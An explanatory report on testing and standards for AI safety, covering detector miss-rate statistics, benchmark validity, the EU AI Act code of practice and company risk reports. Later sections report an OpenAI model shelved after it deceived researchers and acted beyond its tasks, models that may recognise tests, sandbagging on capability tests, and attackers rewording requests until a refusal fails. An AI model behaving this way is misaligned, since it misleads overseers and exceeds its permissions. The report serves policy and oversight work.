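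The tester wants this chance to be at most 5% for a detector that is only just bad enough to fail, with *p* = 1/1,000. Solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000. Dividing three by the miss rate gives approximately the same number. A detector with a miss rate at or above the limit would then pass at most one time in twenty, but this doesn't mean that a detector that passes has a 95% chance of being good.

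A committee can allow some misses if it asks for more approaches. This makes the test fairer to good detectors:

| Misses allowed | Approaches needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | About 6,300 | 39% | 97% |

If the test allows no misses, a detector with a miss rate one-tenth of the limit still fails about a quarter of the time. Its maker will want to try again, but unlimited attempts would let detectors that miss too often pass by chance. A detector exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing once and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The pass rule therefore has to fix the number of attempts and require makers to report all of them.

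A detector can also pass a single overall test despite a dangerous weakness. Suppose 2% of the people in the test are crouching, or 60 out of 3,000, and the detector misses crouching people at a rate of 1 in 100. That is ten times the permitted rate, but the detector still has a 55% chance of catching all 60. To rule this out, the tester could run a separate test for each condition, such as crouching workers or dim light. For twenty conditions, people would have to walk in front of a forklift about 60,000 times, which would take 1,000 hours at one minute each.

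The strict pass rule, which allows no misses, is much harder to meet when each condition is tested separately. A detector that misses 1 in 10,000 people in every condition would have only a 0.25% chance of passing all twenty tests. Allowing two misses per condition raises this to 59%, but increases the total to about 126,000 approaches. A committee would probably have to choose the few conditions that matter most and accept weaker evidence about the others.

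Tests that cover many combinations of conditions are good for finding flaws, but less suited to measuring the miss rate. Borg and colleagues chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of values appeared in at least one scenario. Even if these scenarios were a random sample of real driving, 25 successes would rule out only miss rates above about 11%.

### Why video frames are not separate trials

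The forklift's camera takes 3,000 images in five minutes. If a single worker kneels in front of it the whole time, the images are nearly identical, and a network that recognises her in one will probably recognise her in the rest. The tester has learned about only one encounter, and counting it as 3,000 separate successes would make the evidence look thousands of times stronger than it is.

Statisticians often correct for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

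*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of images, *m* the number of images in each approach, and *r* the correlation between results within an approach, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If there are 30 approaches with 100 images each and *r* is 0.5, the 3,000 images are equivalent to about 59 independent trials, which is far too few to test a limit of 1 in 1,000.

The results of separate approaches can also be correlated. If the same ten employees walk in front of the forklift 300 times each, the test provides a lot of evidence about those ten people but very little about anyone else. SMIRK's final tests used more than 200,000 images but only three human figures, and with the filter on, most of the misses within 50 metres involved one of them. A useful test needs many people in several warehouses, and the tester should analyse the results by person and site as well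 as by approach.

Similar images also cause trouble during development. If frames from the same video appear in both the training and test data, the network can do well on the test by recognising images that are almost the same as those it was trained on. Borg and colleagues therefore kept all the frames from each video together when they divided their development data.

### When the model or the warehouse changes

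Suppose the detector misses someone on approach 2,900, and the maker retrains it with pictures of similar people. The maker can't just run the last 100 approaches and pass the detector, because the earlier successes were achieved by the old network. The recording of the miss is also no longer suitable for the final test, since the developers have used it to improve the network.

Repeating the full test after every update would be safest, but it would discourage makers from fixing problems. A less demanding check is to run the old and new networks on the same recorded approaches and examine every difference. This can reveal that an update has made the detector worse at recognising some people, but only if they appear in the recordings. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage for each update, including tests of the complete system. Bisconti and Galisai want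 providers to decide in advance which changes will trigger a new evaluation, so that they can't set the rule after seeing what the evaluation would cost them.

Moving an unchanged detector to a new warehouse weakens the evidence in a similar way. The 3,000 approaches were a sample from certain buildings, with certain lighting, floors and work clothes. A cold store where everyone wears hooded coats is a different population. Software can help detect such changes. An early version of SMIRK's filter examined the whole image and showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but it was poor at spotting unfamiliar objects. A short test of the forklift at each new site would also be sensible, but it would be too small to establish the miss rate again.

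### Failures too rare to test for

The same arithmetic leads to impractically long tests when the limit is very low. To show with 95% confidence that a system has fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit for integrity level SIL 3), testers need about 30 million hours of operation without one, or about 3,400 years. A thousand forklifts running day and night would take 3.4 years, and the maker could not change the software during that time. The limit for SIL 1 is 100 times higher, so a hundred forklifts could show that the system meets it in about four months.

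If ten people an hour enter the forklift's path and every miss is dangerous, 10⁻⁷ failures per hour corresponds to one miss in 100 million approaches. Showing that the system meets this rate would take about 300 million approaches without a miss.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument at NASA about systems such as aircraft controls. In their example, the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹. Testers with one copy of such a system could expect to wait over a million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

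They also examined a shortcut in which developers fix each fault they find, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. For data from six programs, finding the last fault before the curve reached the target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The same kind of curve drawn through the miss rates of successive versions of a person detector would be no better as evidence about rates that nobody has observed.

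Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise concluded that the most demanding requirements were often near or beyond the limit of what engineers could achieve, and even more often near or beyond the limit of what they could demonstrate. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. They calculated that the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate was no higher than that of American drivers. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the committee behind IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

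This argument applies to conventional software as well as neural networks. It doesn't show that a system is unsafe. A forklift may well have fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, but testing alone can't establish this before it goes on sale.

### Other sources of evidence

**Independent monitors.** If a camera misses 1 person in 1,000 and a laser scanner independently misses 1 in 1,000, both miss the same person once in a million approaches. Testing the two devices separately takes about 6,000 approaches in total, while testing the pair directly for that rate would take 3 million. The calculation holds only if the devices fail independently, and dark clothing can cause both to fail because it reflects little light to either. If the scanner fails in a tenth of the cases where the camera does, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times worse.

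Butler and Finelli argued that experiments can't confirm that failures are independent at the failure rates that matter most. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini) found clear evidence that using different versions of software brings some improvement, but no agreement about how much. Testers can reduce the uncertainty by creating conditions in which the camera fails, such as dark clothing in dim light, and measuring how often the scanner also fails.

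Designers can also reduce how much depends on a number they can't measure. Johnson and Butler take this approach in *Design for Validation*. A forklift that moves slowly wherever people work gives them more time to get out of the way, whatever the detector's true miss rate.

Computing power is much less of an obstacle to simulated testing than it was in 1993, when Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive system. Ten thousand simulated forklifts could complete 30 million hours in about four months, which would give a very precise miss rate, but only for the simulated warehouse. In SMIRK's simulator, almost nothing varied except what the team had scripted, and all the pedestrians had the same radar signature. Borg and colleagues also report that very similar scenarios can produce considerably different results in different simulators.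 Simulation is therefore most convincing for finding failures that testers can then reproduce with a real forklift. To estimate the miss rate with it, they would first have to run the same sample of approaches in simulation and with a real forklift, and show that the results agree.

Engineers usually have some evidence about a detector before they test it. Suppose they consider only two possibilities: it misses either 1 person in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. If experience with earlier versions makes them 90% sure of the better figure, about 830 approaches without a miss raise this to 95%. If they start at 50%, they need about 3,300. The smaller test is legitimate if the 90% is based on good records from similar detectors in similar warehouses. Otherwise, the engineers have left out some 2,400 approaches without evidence to justify it. A standard that allows prior evidence would have to state which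 records count and how much less weight they carry after the detector is retrained.

A safety case can combine test results with other evidence and safeguards, which is more realistic than expecting one test to prove everything. The forklift maker might include a test of 3,000 approaches, measurements of the scanner, a speed limit near blind corners, and a plan for monitoring the machines after sale. The maker must also write down its assumptions, such as how often the camera and scanner fail together.

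However, there is no formula for combining such different kinds of evidence, so two assessors may again disagree. Bisconti and Galisai suggest standard templates and vocabulary to help assessors understand and challenge the argument. These would help, but SMIRK's safety case followed an established template and had 34 items of evidence, yet its published version still contains the conflict between the 1% and 3% limits. A committee can reduce the room for disagreement by writing testable limits where possible, including for the detector's miss rate, the scanner's range and the stopping distance. The safety case then has to justify only the claim that a forklift within those limits is safe enough.

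## Setting safety requirements for general-purpose models

The developer of a *general-purpose model*, such as a language model behind a chatbot or coding agent, can't list the model's operating conditions in advance, because customers keep finding new uses after the release. A forklift maker knows roughly where its machines will work, and it might build such a model into them so that supervisors can give orders in ordinary speech. But on the same day, other customers may use the model to summarise medical records, write software or explain chemistry.

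Sharing one model among many products also splits the knowledge needed for a safety assessment between companies. The forklift maker understands aisles and stopping distances but can't inspect the model's training data, while the developer has the data but doesn't know the warehouse's conditions. A flaw in the model also affects every product at once. If the model misunderstands "stop" in a particular accent, it will do so in every warehouse that uses it.

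Some of the worst possible harms depend on deliberate misuse, which makes failure rates measured in testing less informative. Suppose a committee copied the pass rule for the person detector and required a model to comply with fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for help with a weapon. People who walk in front of a forklift aren't trying to fool its detector, but someone who wants a weapon can keep rewording the request. If each rewording had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a script that made 3,000 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The attacker could then publish the successful wording, which might work almost every time for anyone who copied it.

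### Testing for dangers instead of uses

Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, so the AI Act bases its strictest rules for these models on what they can do and how much harm they could cause. These rules apply to providers of models that pose *systemic risk*, which roughly means a risk of serious harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

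The Joint Research Centre asked a pool of 15 outside experts how to put these rules into practice, and the European Commission released their six studies in October 2025. In one of them, Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, considered whether safety benchmarks could help to identify models with systemic risk. (A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.) The study is a review of existing tests and contains no new experiments. It covers general collections, such as a survey of 144 safety evaluations and the AILUMINATE benchmark, and then looks for tests of the four dangers that the EU's code of practice for these models singles out:

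| Danger | Example of a test | State of the field in 2025, according to Vanschoren |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Whether a model can carry out attacks or falls for instructions hidden in its input | Quite mature |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Whether a model could help someone develop a biological or chemical weapon | Several efforts under way |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether one AI can persuade another to hand over money | Early |
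| Loss of control over the model | How long a task an AI agent can complete on its own | Early |

Vanschoren's main proposal is a "dual trigger", which combines a model's general capabilities with its tendency to do specific kinds of harm. Capability scores alone could miss a moderately capable model that readily helps with cyberattacks, or exaggerate the danger of a very capable model that doesn't.

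Vanschoren proposes testing general-purpose models in two tiers to keep costs down. Every model would first undergo cheap tests of general capability, manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceed a capability threshold, or that people will use in high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis, would then undergo detailed tests for dangers like weapons and cyberattacks.

The two proposals don't fit together well. The second trigger is best justified by models of middling capability that help with cyberattacks, but such a model could fall below the capability threshold, raise no concerns about manipulation or loss of control, and so never reach the cyber tests. Including a short test for each of the four dangers in the first tier would fix this, though it would require more testing.

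The triggers are also hard to separate in practice. The example for loss of control comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of task that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This is a capability score, although it appears in a list of safety benchmarks. It shows what an agent could do without supervision, but not whether it would resist being switched off.

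Vanschoren found many weaknesses in the tests. Many cover only a narrow aspect of safety, and many contain AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Safety researchers have traditionally paid more attention to content, such as biased answers, than to the misuse and security problems that the code of practice emphasises. Providers may also tune a model to a known test, or make it underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities.

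The study gives no value for the capability threshold and proposes that a group of experts from several disciplines set it. Vanschoren suggests that updating the benchmarks every six months would keep them current. At that pace, a committee would need a standard that allowed benchmarks to be replaced without revising the rest of the document.

### Whether a benchmark measures what it claims to

A committee also needs to know what a good score on one of these tests means. A test has *construct validity* if its results are good evidence about what it is meant to measure. A driving test has fairly high construct validity for driving skill, but a written exam about road signs has much less, even if examiners mark it perfectly and each candidate would get the same score on a second attempt.

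Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for evidence of construct validity in 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. They found that 78% of the articles defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The 29 experts who classified the articles agreed only moderately when two of them reviewed the same one, so the exact percentages are less certain than they look.

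A benchmark can have a vague definition and still work. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this more directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Their reasoning was that if two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in much the same order. If they measure different things, their rankings should agree less. The procedure had four main steps:

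1. They grouped benchmarks that claimed to measure similar things under labels such as "bias", "refusal" and "reasoning".
2. They scored every model on every benchmark, using up to 1,000 questions from each, and set aside eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems.
3. They calculated how well the rankings agreed for each pair of benchmarks. The measure is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
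4. They compared pairs with the same label to pairs with different labels.

Benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning consistently agreed with one another, but safety benchmarks often didn't. Agreement between two benchmarks with the same label was frequently close to zero or negative for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content. If a standard required a model to "perform well on a recognised bias benchmark", two competent testers could choose different benchmarks and rank the same models in unrelated orders.

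Desai and colleagues compared three ways of scoring benchmarks: multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers judged by another AI model. Sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a subject label.

Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias test, can reflect reasoning ability as well as bias. A typical question mentions that a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy scores agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Companies often report this score as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

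These results also weaken the case for the dual trigger. Model rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability rankings than to one another. If a safety test mostly reflects how capable the model is, adding it to a capability test provides little new information.

Refusal tests do seem to measure something separate. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones that sounded dangerous. A standard would therefore have to limit both harmful answers and needless refusals, just as a standard for automatic braking has to limit both missed pedestrians and ghost braking.

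Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad. "Bias" may cover several different problems, each of which needs its own test. They included only benchmarks in which each item is a single question and answer, so their results don't cover agents that work for hours, which account for much of the concern about loss of control. But because they published their data, a committee that wants to put a benchmark in a standard can repeat their analysis with modest effort. Since two benchmarks can agree perfectly and both be wrong, the committee would still need other evidence that a good score means less harm.

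### A code of practice in place of a standard

The European Commission has so far relied on a code of practice rather than standards for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted the code, and providers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission put off standards because it wanted to test the code first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach*. No standardisation request for these models had become public by early December 2026.

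Given the state of the benchmarks, waiting seems reasonable. A request would have sent committees to look for tests that researchers had not yet validated. But experience with enforcing the Code is still very short. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports. ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.)

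For models with systemic risk, the Code consists largely of process requirements. Providers must write a safety and security framework that explains how they assess and reduce risk, and they must always consider the four dangers in Vanschoren's review. The third draft, which Vanschoren used, also required evaluations to be accurate, reproducible and applicable to real-world conditions. It mentioned methods including benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people do harm. Providers have to work out which methods give valid results for their models.

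The Code also requires providers to assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. Providers must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". Assessors can easily check whether a company has named someone to own a risk, but they could disagree about whether that person has enough staff, and would probably disagree more often about whether the culture is healthy.

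Even the rules on who is responsible for which risks needed explaining. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses their wording, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and adds a detailed checklist. Such a checklist could become the basis for clauses in a later standard because it turns a general duty into items that someone can verify.

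The most important decision the Code leaves to providers is how much risk is acceptable. Each provider sets and justifies its own criteria, and has to apply them when deciding whether to go ahead with a model. A provider with lax criteria could follow this process faithfully, although the AI Office can question its reasons. The Office is still working out who should check the evidence. It has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, summarised in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

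### Company thresholds in 2026

If companies already have good thresholds, a committee could copy them into a standard. Two cases from 2026 give some idea of how well this would work.

In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on the risks from its own models. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, notes that the previous rating was "very low".

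METR reviewed that section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

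That doubt makes the rating much less informative. Suppose a company's methods always produce a "low" rating when the risk is low, but also produce one in nine out of ten cases when the risk is high. Someone who was 80% sure beforehand that the risk was low should be only 82% sure after seeing a "low" rating. A public standard that adopted these methods would have the same weakness, however strictly a regulator enforced it. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do much damage, the finding may not hold for the next model.

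Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on the internal version of the report and described the review as relatively lightweight. They gave Anthropic the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing their text.

METR had far more access when it examined a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research faster than anyone can manage. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If an outside reviewer with extensive access can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, that threshold isn't a testable requirement. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since its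 previous report. A company may have good reasons to update a threshold as it learns more, but if the threshold is a public limit, someone other than the company needs to approve the change.

Confidentiality also makes it harder to base standards on this evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern may be legitimate, but it would apply even more strongly to a standards committee, because some of its experts work for those developers.

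OpenAI's case shows that a company's own standard can stop a release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October.

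This is good evidence that developers can find serious problems before release and act on them, but weaker evidence that OpenAI chose the right threshold. The public learns about a model that falls short, but can't see how many harmful tendencies the same tests missed in models that passed. A committee would also need to know which tasks OpenAI used, how it counted deceptions, and whether another company's model with the same results should have been held back too.

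The behaviours are more useful to a committee than the threshold. "Actions beyond the assigned task" could become a measure, such as the number of times per 1,000 tasks that an agent opens an account or file it has no permission to use. Laboratories could run the same tasks on several companies' models and check whether their counts for each model agree. Companies that bear the cost of a delay shouldn't choose the acceptable number alone.

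### Safety cases and numerical thresholds

A numerical threshold is attractive to a regulator because everyone can see it in advance, it applies equally to all companies, and developers can't easily reinterpret it just before a launch. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Two people checking the same training records should agree on whether a model exceeds that threshold. But the amount of computation is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a worse one as developers learn to train equally capable models with less.

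Thresholds on behaviour relate more directly to the harm, but behaviour is harder to measure. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. A strict pass mark would increase the incentive to train models specifically to pass the benchmarks.

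A safety case can use evidence that doesn't fit into a single score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured much like a safety case, with eight numbered claims about misalignment, supporting claims and a list of limitations. Its third claim is that hidden, severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. Each argument on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

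As with the forklift's camera and laser scanner, several moderately strong arguments can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent, but these arguments may share a weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Models that behave well only during tests could distort both the results for current models and the company's experience with earlier ones. An assessor can find this problem because the claims are set out separately, whereas a single score would hide it.

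*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) supports safety cases for the most advanced models but criticises how AI researchers have used them. In nuclear power and aviation, engineers start the safety case early in development and keep revising it until the system is retired. Much of the work on AI instead tries to justify a release after the model is finished, on the grounds that tests found nothing dangerous. As Feakins and colleagues point out, aircraft aren't considered safe just because they don't crash in tests. Engineers also have to show that they reduced the risk through design decisions.

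The developer of a language model could decide before training whether to remove certain material on biological weapons from the data, and record why. It could also avoid a new design that makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor. A standard could require such records long before anyone agrees on how to measure the remaining risk. However, Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case can turn into a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

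They also object to a proposal to turn successful safety arguments into fixed rules, because a safety case should suit the particular system and change with it. The objection is sound when it applies to copying a whole argument. If Anthropic's claims about one model became a template, another developer could fill it in without asking whether its own model fails in a different way. The objection is weaker for individual safeguards, where fixed rules can make a safety case easier to check.

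Anthropic's report suggests a good candidate for such a rule. According to the blog post about it, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content, and therefore raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A standard could require developers to send a set of known dangerous requests through every route to the model once a day, and to report within 72 hours if the classifier fails to screen any of them. These figures are invented, and a committee would have to choose its own. Two assessors could check the logs and reach the same verdict, and the test would probably have exposed a gap of this kind within days. The developer would still need to argue in a safety case that working classifiers reduce the risk enough.

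## How the European studies compare with the standards that followed

JTC 21 has now done enough work to test the gap analyses of 2021 and 2023 as predictions. If the analyses were right about what existing standards lacked, the committee should have had to write new standards on those subjects and been able to reuse international ones elsewhere. The 2023 studies were right about most areas, but the 2021 study was badly wrong about quality management. The standards have also taken much longer than the European Commission planned, for reasons that were only partly foreseeable.

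### Predictions and projects

By July 2026, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The table compares the earlier findings with JTC 21's main projects in each area of the Commission's request ("prEN" marks a draft European standard):

| Area | Finding in 2021 | Finding in 2023 | JTC 21's main project | Latest known status |
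|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | ISO/IEC 23894 covers most of it, but nothing covers children's access | ISO/IEC 23894 is mostly guidance, on risks to organisations | prEN 18228 | Draft sent to the Commission by February 2026; in development in July |
| Datasets | Good coverage for systems that learn from data | Partial coverage in IEEE documents | prEN 18284 | In development in July 2026 |
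| Bias | ISO/IEC TR 24027 is a core document | A gap | prEN 18283 | In development in July 2026 |
| Record keeping | Thin coverage | A useful IEEE draft | prEN 18229-1, alongside ISO/IEC 24970 | Both in development in July 2026 |
| Transparency | No gap | Thin coverage in IEEE documents | prEN 18229-2 | In development in July 2026 |
| Human oversight | Only broad guidance | Partial coverage in IEEE documents | prEN 18229-3 | In development in July 2026 |
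| Accuracy and robustness | Among the best-covered areas | No agreed robustness metrics | A general draft, and prEN 18281 on computer vision | General draft finished by February 2026; prEN 18281 in development in July |
| Cybersecurity | Good coverage | No way to trace data and models | prEN 18282 | In development in July 2026 |
| Quality management | Good coverage, with ISO/IEC 42001 as a core document | Thin coverage in IEEE documents | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
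| Conformity assessment | Outside the study | No standards on assessors' skills and tools | prEN 18285 | In development in July 2026 |

Some drafts have probably advanced since July, but EN 18286 is apparently still the only standard the Commission has cited for the AI Act.

### Where the studies were right

The 2023 work was most clearly right about risk management. Soler Garrido and colleagues judged ISO/IEC 23894 insufficient, and JTC 21 went on to write its own standard. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people. This may close the gap on children that Nativi and De Nigris found in 2021.

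The prediction about bias was also correct, though one of the reasons for it turned out to be wrong. ISO/IEC TS 12791, the early draft not counted in the 2023 list, came out in 2024, well before the high-risk rules apply. JTC 21 still decided to write a European standard, which will cover bias from datasets and algorithm design, but only where the provider or user did not intend it.

Record keeping is the area where Europe is most likely to use an international standard. SC 42 and JTC 21 are developing the logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 in parallel. ETUC expects the standard to support the Act's record-keeping requirement at least in part, if the Commission approves. An international standard makes sense here because a useful log, like a test method, is much the same whoever bears the risk.

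The 2023 finding on robustness has held up much better than the 2021 scores. In February 2026, JTC 21 had a general draft on accuracy and robustness, the second part of its "trustworthiness framework". By July the committee had reorganised the framework into parts on logging, transparency and human oversight, and the Luxembourg data sheet listed no general standard on accuracy and robustness. The data sheet names only major projects, so the work may be continuing under another number. But Europe still has no harmonised standard in this area, five years after Nativi and De Nigris gave several documents the maximum score for it.

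These successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the organisations that made the predictions also influenced the outcome. The Joint Research Centre did most of the gap studies, and its staff later helped the Commission review JTC 21's drafts. The Commission decides which standards get legal effect, so if it considers an international standard inadequate, JTC 21 has a strong reason to write a new one, whether or not the Commission is right. The match between predictions and projects therefore shows that the Commission and its researchers have been consistent. Evidence that products made under the new standards hurt fewer people would be more convincing, but nobody can collect it yet.

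### Where they were wrong

The biggest mistake in Nativi and De Nigris's 2021 study was counting ISO/IEC 42001 as a core standard. The European Commission later ruled it unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, partly because the standard and the Act define risk differently.

The 2021 method was likely to miss this mismatch, because a clause on managing risk counted as relevant even if the risk was that a company would lose money. To find it, the experts would have had to ask who was at risk in each clause.

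CEN and CENELEC put ISO/IEC 42001 to a public enquiry in early 2026 with a view to adopting it as an ordinary European standard rather than a harmonised one. If they adopt it, a forklift maker could follow a European standard on AI management without gaining a presumption of conformity, which may confuse buyers and small companies.

The gap studies also contained little warning of problems between standards. About a dozen European Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission says the main problems were with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. An analyst who compares documents with the law one at a time is likely to miss overlaps between drafts, though Bezombes and colleagues had warned of such overlaps in cybersecurity. JTC 21 is now writing a separate technical report to explain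 how its standards relate to one another.

Nativi and De Nigris had suggested sector-specific standards for human oversight, but JTC 21 is writing a general one, in line with the Commission's preference for horizontal standards. The result may well be the same kind of broad guidance that the 2021 study found unsatisfactory.

A list of gaps also doesn't predict the order in which a committee will fill them. By July 2026 JTC 21 had published EN 18274, on the competence of professional AI ethicists, while its standard on risk management was still a draft. The Commission did not ask for a standard on ethicists in any of the ten areas of its request. EN 18274 was probably easier to agree on, and its publication shows that a committee's output depends on what its members want to write as well as on what the law needs.

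### From the first deadline to the first citation

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission issues its first request, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final text of the AI Act |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission issues its second request |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures |
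| January 2026 | The draft of EN 18286 fails its public enquiry |
| July 2026 | Lawmakers postpone the high-risk rules; CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | The high-risk rules apply |

The second request formally allowed only about ten weeks. A timeline from the Council of the EU gives the new deadline as August 2026, and people seem to have worked towards that date instead. The high-risk rules were due to take effect the same month, but the timeline projected delivery of the standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. So even under this plan, companies might have had to comply with the law before the standards existed.

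The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards when they met on 14–16 October 2025. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft to skip its formal vote if the public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls these measures exceptional and temporary, and says they were meant to make the standards available by the end of 2026.

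Skipping the vote saves time but means publishing a standard with known problems. Under the October rules, JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. National members and others sent 1,288 comments on EN 18286 alone. If a draft with that many comments had narrowly passed, the committee could have published it without addressing any of them, and companies would have used the unrevised text until the next version. The Commission could still refuse to cite such a standard.

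EN 18286 could not take this shortcut because of its enquiry result. A draft needs the support of enough national members, representing enough of the population, and ETUC reports that EN 18286 fell short on both counts when the enquiry closed at the end of January 2026. JTC 21 scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to settle the remaining disputes. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

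From the first request to the citation took 41 months. The Commission had originally allowed 23 months for all ten areas.

EN 18286, the first standard to arrive, covers quality management and is among those with the least to do with how a product behaves. The Commission assesses harmonised standards against a checklist under which requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A quality management standard can hardly avoid setting requirements for the company, since the Act itself does so. A forklift maker that follows EN 18286 can show that it has proper procedures for testing its person detector, but it will not find a cited standard on how to measure the detector's misses.

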